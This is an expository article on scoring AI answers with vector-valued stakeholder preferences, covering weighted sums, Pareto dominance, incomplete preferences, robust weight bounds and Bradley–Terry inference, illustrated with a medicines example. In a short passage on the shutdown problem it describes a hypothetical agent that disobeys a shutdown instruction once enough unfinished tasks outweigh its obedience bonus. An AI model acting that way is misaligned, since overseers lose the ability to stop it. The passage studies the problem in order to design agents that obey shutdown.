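# Latent utility and vector-valued stakeholder preferences in scoring AI answers

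## What is scored, for whom, and what cannot be observed

Scoring an AI answer means giving it a value so that somebody can compare it with other answers to the same question. Developers score answers to train language models and to choose between them, and companies do it before they release a system to customers. The scorer is either a human (a rater) or a language model that scores or compares answers (an AI judge).

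An AI answer can be correct but badly sourced, complete but risky, or safe but expensive, and the people it affects weigh these qualities differently. A single score therefore combines a judgement about the answer's qualities with a judgement about how much each one matters, and to whom.

Decision analysts separated these judgements long before language models existed. In the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, analysts identify the stakeholders, tabulate how each option performs on each criterion, and only then elicit the stakeholders' preferences. *Evaluating an integrated care pathway for frail elderly patients in Norway* also measures performance and sets weights in separate steps, with patients, informal carers, professionals, payers and policy makers as the stakeholders.

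### One answer, several stakeholders

An attribute is one quality that somebody assesses in an answer. Rubrics, the written guides that scorers follow, usually call it a "criterion". The answer's scores on all its attributes, kept separate, form its attribute vector, z = (z₁, …, zₖ). If the attributes are correctness, grounding, completeness, harm and cost, z is a list of five numbers.

A stakeholder s is a person or organisation that the answer affects: the user, the company that deploys the system, or a third party who never sees the conversation. Each stakeholder has a value function vₛ, which maps the answer's attribute vector z to its overall utility for that stakeholder, uₛ = vₛ(z). This function is specific to a situation. A pharmacist with a queue at the counter may value an answer quite differently from the same pharmacist writing guidance for a hospital ward.

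A scalarisation is any rule that reduces a vector to one number. The most common is the weighted sum, vₛ(z) = w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ, where each weight reflects how much the stakeholder cares about that attribute. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) uses the same setup for games, in which each player receives a vector of payoffs and has a utility function, often a weighted sum, that maps it to a single number.

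Utility is latent, meaning researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it, as health economists have long done. In *Preferences for transitional HIV care among people living with HIV*, a study of people recently released from prison in Zambia, participants chose between designed combinations of service attributes, and the researchers estimated from these choices how much each attribute contributed to utility.

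An answer's utility profile is a vector that lists its utility for each stakeholder, here the patient, the pharmacist and the company. It is easy to confuse with the attribute vector, which describes the answer itself. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, illustrate the difference with two commuters. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, while a train costs 5 and takes 30. Cost and time are the attributes, and each commuter applies a separate utility function to them. A commuter can settle the trade-off between money and time alone, but neither commuter's weights determine how to trade one commuter's utility against the other's.

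Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define utility as the change in a person's capability that comes from using a system in a given setting, so they object to attaching utility to an answer at all. They treat capability as a vector, with indicators such as decision quality, retention and safety. They permit a weighted sum when a deployment decision requires a ranking, but only as "a reporting step rather than a definitional one". Their objection is strong when use is repeated, because a student who gets a perfect answer every evening may learn very little. It is weaker for a one-off question about two tablets, where the patient gains more or less what the answer supplies.

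### Correctness and grounding

Correctness concerns the world: are the claims true? Grounding concerns the sources: does the material behind the answer support the claims?

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a test for grounding. A statement s passes if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s", where P is the passage the system supplies with s. In one of the paper's examples, a passage giving George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month his album *Wonderwall Music* was released (November 1968) supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although the hearer has to do the subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the test, taking the source as a given reference and assigning its quality to a separate measure.

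A true claim may therefore fail a check against its cited sources. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found that about 27% of the claims annotated in the bodies of articles on notable people had no support in their publicly accessible cited sources. This figure measures sourcing and does not estimate how many of those claims are false.

A false claim may also pass if its citation supports it. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 pairs of claims, one correct and the other plausible but wrong, each with a citation that matched it. A growing share of the correct claims was then replaced with the wrong ones. The score from FACT, a metric that checks claims only against their own citations, stayed the same no matter how many claims were replaced. The paper's own factuality metric, which looks for outside evidence, fell roughly in line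 with the rising share of false claims. The set is small, and a citation-only metric could hardly have behaved otherwise, but the result matters because such metrics are in common use.

The same team scored three open-source research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Citation integrity combines how many claims carry a citation with how many citations hold up. The agent that scored highest on this measure, at 15.92, had the lowest factuality score, 44.64. The agent with the highest factuality score, 58.15, scored only 4.78 on citation integrity, mainly because it rarely cited sources for its claims.

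Grounding and factuality are still related. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ungrounded claims are less factual than grounded ones, so a rubric that gives points for both partly counts the same thing twice. A grounding score also depends on which sources count. In the same study, some claims were not supported by the citation beside them but were supported by another source cited in the same answer, or by a search result that the answer never cited.

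*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes fabricated and misattributed references that mislead patients when they try to verify health information. Even when an answer is correct, a patient cannot use a bad reference to check it.

### Completeness, harm and cost

Levinson and Feldman (2026), in *From Performance to Purpose*, define completeness as how fully a response addresses all the aspects of a query that its intended use requires. Completeness under this definition depends on the stakeholder, because a patient and a pharmacist intend different uses. In practice, evaluators score every answer against one fixed list of required points, and differences between stakeholders appear in the weights.

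Harm is the damage an answer may do to the user or to others. Shrivastava and Aoyagui (2025), in *DICE*, consider a psychiatrist who wants a language model to help with preliminary evaluations. A patient with schizophrenia might ask it how to remove a chip from their brain. The psychiatrist would want to know whether the model actively discourages the attempt, because a fluent answer that follows the instruction would be the worst one.

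Cost covers fees, hardware, energy and the user's time. Shrivastava and Aoyagui count latency as a cost and point to research systems that take tens of minutes to produce one reply. Harm and cost differ from the other attributes because lower values are better. The simplest fix is to score their avoidance, so that 1 means no harm or negligible cost and a higher score is better for every attribute in the vector.

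### Questions with a right answer, and others

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) models a system's utility in two ways, depending on whether the question has one right answer. The objective model applies when it does, as with whether a scan shows a tumour. A system earns utility by matching the truth, and disagreement among raters is noise, because some of them are wrong. When the answer depends on the person, as with whether a joke is funny, the subjective model treats every rater's label as a valid judgement and defines utility as the expected score against a rater picked at random.

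A classifier's score depends on the choice of model. Suppose 60% of raters would label each post in a set a violation, and a classifier flags them all. Under the subjective model, its utility is 0.6 because it agrees with 60% of people on each post. If it is scored against a panel's majority vote instead, its score approaches 1 as the panel grows, and the 40% who disagree eventually have no effect on the result. Resnick and colleagues therefore advise scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the scores.

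Shrivastava and Aoyagui leave accuracy out of their list of universal dimensions because some tasks, such as creative writing and open-ended brainstorming, have no correctness score.

Even when a question is objective and the facts are the same for everyone, stakeholders can have different value functions. A patient suffers the same harm from a missed tumour whether it was easy or hard to spot. But the hospital, as Resnick and colleagues point out, may face more liability for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that only 60% would have caught.

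### Two medicines

Whether two medicines can be taken together is a matter of pharmacology, but which of two accurate answers is better depends on who has to act on it. The three answers below have invented scores from 0 to 1, where a higher score for harm or cost means the answer avoids more of it.

| Answer | Correctness | Grounding | Completeness | Harm | Cost | Patient's utility | Pharmacist's utility |
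|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

One answer Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, so anyone who prefers more of each attribute can discard C without assigning weights to the attributes.

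Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their ranking depends on the weights. The patient cares most about harm and correctness, with weights of (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) in the order of the table. That gives A a utility of 0.27 + 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.85, against 0.76 for B. The pharmacist can handle safety personally and wants complete information, so the weights are (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1). With these weights, A's utility falls to 0.65 and B's rises to 0.82.

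The two answers are equally correct, so the weight on correctness doesn't affect which one wins. A wins if its weighted leads on grounding (0.3), harm (0.2) and cost (0.2) add up to more than B's weighted lead on completeness (0.4). An evaluator who checked only correctness would report a tie, and both stakeholders would disagree.

A has the utility profile (0.85, 0.65) and B has (0.76, 0.82), so B has the higher average, 0.79 to 0.75. Taking the average is a further scalarisation, this time across people. It assumes that a hundredth of a point means as much to the patient as to the pharmacist, and nothing in the table justifies that assumption.

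### From attributes to proxies

Evaluators cannot observe the last two columns. They observe a proxy, a signal such as a vote, a click or a judge's score that stands in for latent utility. A stakeholder's value function maps the answer's attributes to a latent utility, which the proxy then reflects. With a rubric, evaluators start from the attributes and compute a utility using weights that somebody chose. With choice data, they work back from the proxy, for example by using the Bradley–Terry model to infer latent scores from pairwise choices. Error can enter at three places.

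The first step is to measure the attributes. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, audited 4,649 citations to real papers and found that 15.9% or 10.6% pointed to a paper that gave no support for the claim, apparently depending on which of two judge models checked them. Sometimes the criteria are at fault. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) traces the most frequent disagreement between judges about relevance to a rubric in which relevance overlaps with factual support, so judges split over sources that cover the right topic but have the wrong facts.

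The effect of a scoring error depends on the weights. The patient's margin for A over B is 0.09. Harm has a weight of 0.4, so a judge who lowers A's harm score from 0.9 to 0.65 reverses the verdict. An error in A's grounding score cannot reverse it, because even a score of zero would only produce a tie.

Someone also has to supply the value function. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a patient choosing a treatment for a serious illness, who cares about the chance of a cure and about side effects but would find it very difficult to state in advance an exact function for every trade-off between them. A company that writes a rubric for such a patient is guessing, and in the medicines example a modest error can change the result. Moving the patient's weights a little more than a third of the way towards the pharmacist's changes the better answer for the patient from A to B. If the patient can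 state only ranges for the weights, every weighting within them is admissible, and different weightings may favour different answers. The form of the function can also be wrong. For example, a patient who refuses any answer scoring below 0.8 on harm will reject B however complete it is.

The remaining error comes from inferring utility from the proxy. *Patient Preferences for Long-Term Implant Care in Cochlear, Glaucoma and Cardiovascular Diseases* uses random utility theory, in which the latent utility of option i is Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ. The measured attributes explain the systematic part, Vᵢ, while the random part, εᵢ, covers unrecorded attributes, measurement error and differences in taste. A patient for whom answer A is better may still vote for B because it is longer and looks more thorough.

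Collecting more votes reduces random noise but doesn't correct a proxy that tracks the wrong thing, a failure that Mondal and Bhardwaj call proxy displacement. In one of their cases, code-generation systems with high scores for passing tests still introduced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of solutions.

More data also doesn't help when the proxy and the system under test make the same mistakes. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which human labels are right on 90% of items. A flawless classifier then agrees with the labels 90% of the time. A classifier that is right on only 80% of items also agrees with them 90% of the time if it repeats every human mistake and adds its own on another 10%. An evaluator who sees only the 90% agreement rate can't tell which classifier produced it.

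## Formal results on when one number can represent one stakeholder

Evaluators who infer a patient's utility from votes or ratings assume that one number per answer can represent the patient's preferences. Decision theorists have proved theorems about when this assumption holds for a single person and what remains possible when it fails.

### Four axioms and one number

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in 1947. It covers preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with given probabilities. An AI answer is a lottery for the patient who reads it, since it may turn out right or wrong. The theorem has four axioms:

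- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the person prefers.

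If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The proof constructs u by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. If the patient's 0.85 for answer A in the medicines example is a utility of this kind, the patient is indifferent between getting A for certain and taking a gamble with an 85% chance of the best possible answer and a 15% chance of the worst.

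Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant leaves every preference unchanged, so the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. The theorem therefore gives no common unit for comparing two people's utilities.

For one person, though, the result makes a strong case for a single score. It applies to any number of attributes. If a patient cares about five qualities and satisfies the axioms, one number can still represent how much they value each answer, so the fact that answers have several qualities is not enough to rule out a single score. Anyone who wants a vector for a single stakeholder must either reject an axiom or argue that the number exists but nobody knows it.

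In experiments on the Allais paradox, people's choices between gambles depart from the predictions of expected utility, which is evidence against the independence axiom as a description of behaviour. The completeness and continuity axioms are bigger problems for scoring answers.

### When the number is a weighted sum

The theorem doesn't specify how u depends on the attributes. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, gives the conditions under which attributes can be added up. When the attribute scores are certain, the main condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that a stakeholder's trade-offs within any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. If this condition holds, at least three attributes matter, and some technical assumptions are met, the value function can be written as v(z) = v₁(z₁) + … + vₖ(zₖ).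 The usual weighted sum also requires every vᵢ to be a straight line rather than a curve.

Under uncertainty, the condition is stricter. Preferences between lotteries must depend only on the probability of each level of each attribute, not on which levels occur together.

Preferences over correctness and completeness can easily violate this condition. Suppose a patient assigns a utility of 1 to an answer that is correct and complete, 0.5 to one that is correct but partial, and 0 to any wrong answer, however complete. An additive function must add the same amount for completeness whether the answer is correct or wrong. Here completeness adds 0.5 to a correct answer and nothing to a wrong one, so no choice of weights can reproduce the patient's utilities.

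The error carries over to comparisons between systems. Imagine two systems that each answer 100 questions:

| | Correct and complete | Correct but partial | Wrong but complete | Wrong and partial | Patient's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Second system | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both systems are correct half the time and complete half the time, so every additive score rates them equally, although the first is worth twice as much to the patient. Reporting average correctness and average completeness separately doesn't distinguish them either, because each average is the same for both systems. The evaluator has to consider the attributes of each answer together before averaging.

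This patient still has a single utility. If c and m stand for correctness and completeness, each either 0 or 1, the function 0.5c + 0.5cm fits exactly, with the product cm as an interaction term. An evaluator can also replace completeness with the number of required points that the answer covers correctly. The only change under either approach is that the utility is no longer a simple sum of the original scores.

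### Answers that a stakeholder cannot compare

The completeness axiom requires a person to have a preference, or a considered indifference, between every two options. It does not concern how complete an answer is. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without this axiom. He thought it was inaccurate as a description of real life and hard to accept even as a norm.

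Two options are incomparable for someone who neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Slightly improving one option distinguishes incomparability from indifference. For example, if a cautious answer becomes slightly cheaper, a patient who was indifferent between it and a thorough one will take the cautious answer, while a patient who can't compare them will still hesitate.

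A pharmacist who needs both medicines herself might care about both value functions in the medicines example. She prefers either A or B to C, which is worse under both functions. But she can't rank A against B, because the patient's weights favour A and the pharmacist's favour B.

*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) represents preferences that leave some options unranked with a set of utility functions, U. A person likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q if and only if p has at least as high an expected utility under every function in U. If two functions rank p and q in opposite orders, the lotteries are incomparable. The result requires the other standard axioms and a technical condition on the set of outcomes, and the set of utilities is unique in a well-defined sense. Representing a single stakeholder can therefore require a vector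 of utilities.

*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) explains what Aumann's single function keeps and what it loses. The function respects every preference the person has, so maximising it never selects an option when the person prefers another available one. But it also ranks pairs of options that the person can't rank. For example, the average of the pharmacist's two functions correctly puts C last, but it also puts B above A, although she can't rank those two. The average is therefore enough for choosing an acceptable answer, but it doesn't show where the pharmacist is undecided.

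Evren points out that a function in the set of utilities that Dubra and colleagues derive may tie two options even though the person strictly prefers one. For instance, a function that gives cost zero weight ties two answers that differ only in cost, so an evaluator who uses it alone may choose the more expensive one. Evren's theorem, which rests on a different continuity assumption, gives a set in which every function respects every strict preference.

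Stakeholders may be undecided about facts as well as values, like a patient who is unsure both how likely a drug interaction is and how much they would mind it. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* covers such cases by dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. A convex set of expected utilities then represents the preferences, and the utility of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. At least one member of the set must pair a single probability distribution with a single utility function.

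### Forced choices

Developers commonly train language models on data from annotators who see two answers and must pick one. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that such annotators cannot report that the answers are incomparable. They use a game in which a machine learns a person's utility from the person's stated preferences, then acts, does nothing or defers to the person. If the person's choices contain errors, a machine that relies on a single estimate of the utility never defers. Deferring can be the machine's best move only if it also models its own uncertainty.

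Benavoli and colleagues then consider a fully rational person with two utilities, ν₁ and ν₂. When forced to choose, the person combines them as wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂, but draws a slightly different w each time, around an intended value t. The probability of choosing x over y is roughly Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is x's lead over y when w = t. The noise σ grows with the gap between x's lead on ν₁ and its lead on ν₂, so it tends to be largest when the two utilities rank x and y in opposite orders.

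For example, suppose x leads by 0.2 on ν₁ and trails by 0.4 on ν₂. The intended weight on ν₁ is 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. At the intended weight y is better by 0.04, yet under the formula the person chooses x about 27% of the time. If x led on both utilities, the person would choose it every time. The machine treats the person as someone who makes mistakes, and a machine without uncertainty will stop deferring to them even though they have made none. Letting annotators mark pairs as incomparable removes the problem, because deferring to a rational person is never a dominated move.

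Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start". This goes further than their proof, which shows what happens if annotators resolve conflicts by drawing weights at random, but not that they do. The recommendation is still sound on weaker grounds, because a forced choice is recorded the same way whether the answers are too close in value for the annotator to tell apart or each is much better in some respect. The choice matters little in the first case but may matter a great deal in the second.

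### Does every choice reveal a trade-off?

A defender of single scores can reply that someone always makes a trade-off, because the patient receives one answer and the company releases one system, and that it is more honest to write the trade-off down.

This is right as a claim about decisions, but it needs testing as a claim about preferences, and a single choice is little evidence. If a person who uses a weighted sum picks A over B in the medicines example, we learn only that they give A's leads on the other criteria at least as much total weight as B's lead on completeness. The patient's weights meet this condition, but so do equal weights and many others.

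If a person weighs the criteria the same way each time, several of their choices together would narrow down the weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, checked for this consistency in MultiPref, a dataset in which raters compare pairs of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. For each of 80 raters, they looked for a single set of weights that would explain all of the rater's choices in up to four early comparisons where the criteria conflicted. They found one for 78 raters, and for 76 when they used up to eight comparisons per rater.

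The result favours the reply, but the test was easy to pass. At the limit of four, the raters supplied 180 comparisons, a little over two each, and two choices seldom contradict each other. Predicting later choices was a harder test. The inferred weights settled 110 later comparisons that Pareto dominance had left open. Where the rater had a strict overall preference, the weights picked the wrong answer in 16 of 106 cases (15%), compared with an error rate of 0.7% for comparisons settled by dominance. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time, so the weights do contain information about the raters. But they are much less reliable when a comparison involves a trade-off, perhaps because the weights shift, the ratings are noisy or a weighted sum is the wrong form.

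When people can't rank two options, they can also choose without trading anything off. Evren describes two-stage models of choice, in which a person first discards every option that is worse than another and then picks among the rest by a secondary criterion. The pharmacist who can't rank A against B may send the shorter one. An analyst could fit weights to that choice, but they would describe her preference for short messages, and a developer couldn't learn from them how she values safety against detail.

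### Options that no weighting selects

Even a stakeholder with stable weights may want an answer that no weighted sum ranks first. Suppose two attributes matter, completeness and avoiding harm, and answers are scored on them in that order. An exhaustive but dangerous answer scores (1, 0), a harmless but empty refusal scores (0, 1), and a partial, moderately safe answer scores (0.4, 0.4). None of the three dominates another.

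With a weight of w on completeness, the dangerous answer scores w, the refusal scores 1 − w and the third answer scores 0.4. Since w and 1 − w sum to 1, one of them is always at least 0.5, so the third answer loses under every weighting. A developer who chooses by weighted sum gets the dangerous answer when w is above 0.5 and the refusal when it is below.

Maximising a weighted sum can select only options on the outer edge of the region that the options and their mixtures span, and (0.4, 0.4) lies inside the line joining the other two. A coin toss between those two answers gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better on both counts. Evren's results show that this matters when the available options don't include every probabilistic mixture. Maximising the utilities in the person's set then finds only the options that no mixture beats. If every mixture is available, every undominated option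 maximises some utility in the set.

If the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, averaging them is legitimate and the coin toss really is better than the third answer. If they are rubric scores, the average may be meaningless, because a patient never receives the (0.5, 0.5) answer, only a dangerous one or an empty one.

A different single-number formula can select the third answer. Taking the square root of each score before adding turns 0.4 into 0.63, and the third answer then wins for any w between about 0.37 and 0.63. Scoring each answer by its worst attribute also selects the third answer, since its worst score is 0.4 and the others' is 0.

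### Gates, vetoes and strict priority

All weighted sums are compensatory, so enough completeness can make up for any amount of harm. Stakeholders who reject that can use several other kinds of rule.

A gate sets a minimum score that each answer must reach on its own. The patient who refuses any answer below 0.8 on harm is applying a gate, and only A passes it. A weighted sum can then rank the answers that pass. The drawback is that the gate rejects a 0.79 and accepts a 0.80, even though the judge who assigned those scores may be unable to tell them apart.

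A veto stops one answer from ranking above another if it trails by too much on some attribute. With a limit of 0.15 on harm, B can't rank above A, which it trails by 0.2, but it can still rank above C, which has the same harm score as B. The gate would have rejected B even if C were the only alternative. The veto doesn't rank A above B either, so the pair has no ranking for the pharmacist, whose weights favour B.

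Under lexicographic priority, the stakeholder compares answers on the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties. With harm first and correctness second, A ranks first because it beats B and C on harm. B and C tie on harm, so B ranks second because it beats C on correctness. A would still rank first if its lead on harm were only 0.001.

Giving one good strict priority over another violates the continuity axiom, because no chance of gaining the less important good can compensate for even a small increase in the risk to the more important one. Benavoli and colleagues defend such preferences, which they call non-Archimedean because no number of small gains adds up to a large one. Their example is the shutdown problem, the challenge of designing an agent that shuts down when told to, never blocks or presses the shutdown button itself, and is otherwise useful.

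Benavoli and colleagues first try an ordinary utility with a bonus, γ, for obeying the shutdown instruction. This works for one task if γ exceeds the most the agent could gain from it. But suppose γ is 10 and each task is worth 3. The agent obeys when one task is unfinished but disobeys when four are, because together they are worth 12. If the number of tasks has no limit, enough of them will outweigh any finite γ. An infinite γ makes all obedient actions equally good, so the agent no longer prefers useful work to useless work. They therefore use two numbers, one for obedience and one for task value, and compare task value only between actions that tie on obedience.

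The argument is strongest when gains can accumulate without limit, but scores for a single answer are bounded and usually come in steps. If harm is scored in steps of 0.1 and the other weights add up to 1, a single number can give strict priority to avoiding harm with any weight on harm above 10.

Uncertainty is a more serious difficulty, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge it. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that puts "do not kill" strictly first may never drive out to fetch a coffee. Similarly, nearly all useful medical advice carries some risk, so an evaluator who puts avoiding harm strictly first may always prefer a refusal. A gate that tolerates a small stated risk avoids this problem. The shutdown instruction suits strict priority better because it is clear whether the agent has obeyed.

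### Prices and scales

Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, argues that converting everything into money doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because the conversion rates contain them. In his example, a price of €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide depends on whom the analysts asked, what those people could afford to pay and how the analysts discounted the future. It doesn't follow from the physics of emissions. A price list for an AI system's errors would depend on similar choices.

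Wolfert also denies that equal sums of money have equal value. Even to one person, a euro of safety may not matter as much as a euro of delay. If one party gains €1 million and another loses €1 million, the total is zero, but that does not mean the second party accepts the result. Wolfert does not object to adding up actual expenses, but the cheapest option is best only if low cost was the sole goal.

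Points have the same weakness as euros, because a weight has no meaning apart from the scale of the score it multiplies. If an analyst multiplies a score by a, its weight w has to become w/a to preserve the trade-off. In the medicines example, a stakeholder with weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) on correctness, grounding, completeness, harm and cost prefers B to A by 0.05. Analysts often make scores comparable by rescaling each attribute so that the worst of the three answers gets 0 and the best gets 1. If they do that here and keep the same weights, A beats B by 0.1.

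Adding a fourth answer that nobody would choose can reverse the result again. Suppose it matches C except for a harm score of 0. The harm scale now runs from 0 to 0.9, A's rescaled lead on harm falls from 1 to 0.22, and B wins by about 0.06, although the stakeholder's preferences haven't changed. Evaluators who ask for weights should therefore ask about specific changes, such as how much completeness a person would give up to raise the harm score from 0.7 to 0.9.

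Wolfert notes that Pareto dominance also assumes a direction of improvement, while people often want a target level. A patient may want an answer of about 200 words and dislike both shorter and longer ones.

Wolfert's alternative is to ask each person how desirable each level of each attribute is, exclude any option that falls below someone's minimum, convert the remaining values to a common scale and add them up with weights. The result is still a weighted sum, though with better inputs. Wolfert asserts that his normalisation gives different people a common unit of preference, and somebody still has to decide how much each person counts. His criticism is most useful as a demand that evaluators measure the trade-offs they build into a score, and it applies to his own method too.

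### Verdicts that hold under every admissible weighting

An evaluator who knows something about a stakeholder's weights, but not their exact values, can work with ranges. Pan and colleagues apply this idea to AI evaluation. They define a set W of admissible weights and compute the lowest and highest values of w·(A − B), the weighted difference between answers A and B, over all w in W. A wins if the lowest value is above zero, B wins if the highest is below zero, and otherwise there is no identified verdict.

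In the medicines example, A − B is (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0.2, 0.2). Suppose each weight may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6, as long as they add up to 1. The worst case for A puts 0.6 on completeness and 0.1 on everything else, which gives a weighted difference of −0.17. The best case puts 0.6 on grounding and 0.1 on everything else, which gives +0.18. Neither answer is therefore better under all the allowed weights.

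With weights between 0.1 and 0.25, the worst case for A puts 0.25 on completeness, 0.25 on correctness (where the answers tie), 0.1 on grounding, and the remaining 0.4 on harm and cost. A still leads by −0.10 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.01, so it wins under every allowed weighting.

That verdict depends on who set the bounds. The narrower range excludes the patient, who puts 0.4 on harm, and the pharmacist, who puts 0.6 on completeness. The verdict also depends on the scores being exact. If B's completeness were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the minimum would fall to −0.0025 and there would be no winner.

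The method comes from robust ordinal regression, which Pan and colleagues credit to Greco and colleagues (2008). Stakeholders can compare a few reference options instead of stating bounds themselves. The analyst then keeps every weighting that agrees with their answers, as in the test with the MultiPref raters. An option is necessarily preferred if it ranks higher under all of these weightings.

Pan and colleagues prove that narrowing the set of weights can add verdicts but never reverse one, so an evaluator can start with wide bounds and tighten them as the stakeholder says more. They also prove that the rule finds every verdict the admissible weights support, so any method that produces more verdicts must be using an extra assumption.

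A rule that often withheld a verdict would have little practical use. Pan and colleagues measured how often a verdict was possible in HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare AI systems on four criteria and name an overall winner. Pareto dominance alone settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Restricting each criterion's weight to between 0.2 and 0.4 raised this to 80.5%. When the person had named an overall winner, the verdicts based on dominance disagreed with it 0.9% of the time, and the verdicts added by restricting the weights disagreed 3.9% of the time. Dominance may settle fewer cases elsewhere, since people who have already picked a favourite may rate it higher on everything.

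Bounds on the weights can also protect one attribute without giving it strict priority. In a second version, Pan and colleagues let the weight on trust, ethics and safety rise to 0.55 and lowered the minimum for each criterion to 0.1. An answer ahead on three criteria still won if it was behind only on a criterion other than safety. If it was behind on safety, the worst case was 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, and the rule did not rank the two answers.

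When someone still needs a winner, Pan and colleagues recommend stating the extra assumption. In the medicines case, for example, equal weights put A ahead of B by 0.06. A reader who disagrees can then see which assumption to dispute.

The calculation works for any utility that is linear in its weights. It also covers the patient who sees no value in completeness when an answer is wrong, provided the evaluator adds the product of correctness and completeness as another column with its own weight. Vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules, applied before or alongside the weighted comparison.

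## Formal results on recovering hidden utility from choices

Few patients could write down their weights, or even bounds on them, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Evaluators therefore often infer utilities from many such choices.

The models for recovering hidden utility from choices come from psychology and economics. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things compares noisy impressions of them. The economist Daniel McFadden later applied the same idea, called random utility, to decisions such as how to travel to work.

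### From random utility to the Bradley–Terry model

Utility is again the sum of a systematic part and a random part, Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ, and a rater picks answer A over answer B if A's total is higher. The probability that the rater picks A depends on the gap between the systematic parts, d = V_A − V_B, and on the distribution of the random parts.

The Bradley–Terry model follows if the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Suppose A's noise happens to be x. A then wins if B's noise is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−(x+d))). Averaging over all values of x and substituting t = e^(−x) gives

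P(A wins) = ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. The result is the logistic function, σ(d). A gap of 0 gives A 50% of the votes, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

Thurstone's version uses normally distributed noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer a mean utility r and a standard deviation s. Answer A is then preferred to answer B with probability Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A large s can represent an answer that raters disagree about.

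Analysts usually fit either model by maximum likelihood, finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. AI developers then train a language model to write answers with high fitted scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Ten answers form 45 pairs, each with its own vote share, and the Bradley–Terry model describes all 45 shares with only nine free scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that this simplicity forces the predicted votes to follow one consistent ranking. The model therefore can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

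### What votes leave open

The formula depends only on the gap d, so adding 10 to both utilities doesn't change the votes. Two excellent answers can produce the same votes as two dangerous ones, so a Bradley–Terry score can't show whether an answer would pass a gate.

An analyst can also add a different constant to each person's utilities without changing anyone's ranking or votes. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give every user a separate list of scores and centre each list at zero, because the votes don't determine its level. The choice of constants matters to a company that wants to protect whoever fares worst. Suppose A and B are worth 2 and 0 to a patient, and 0 and 4 to a pharmacist. The lowest utility is 0 under either answer. If we add 1 to both of the patient's utilities, the lowest becomes 0 for A and 1 for B,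 so B looks fairer. If we add 1 to both of the pharmacist's instead, A looks fairer.

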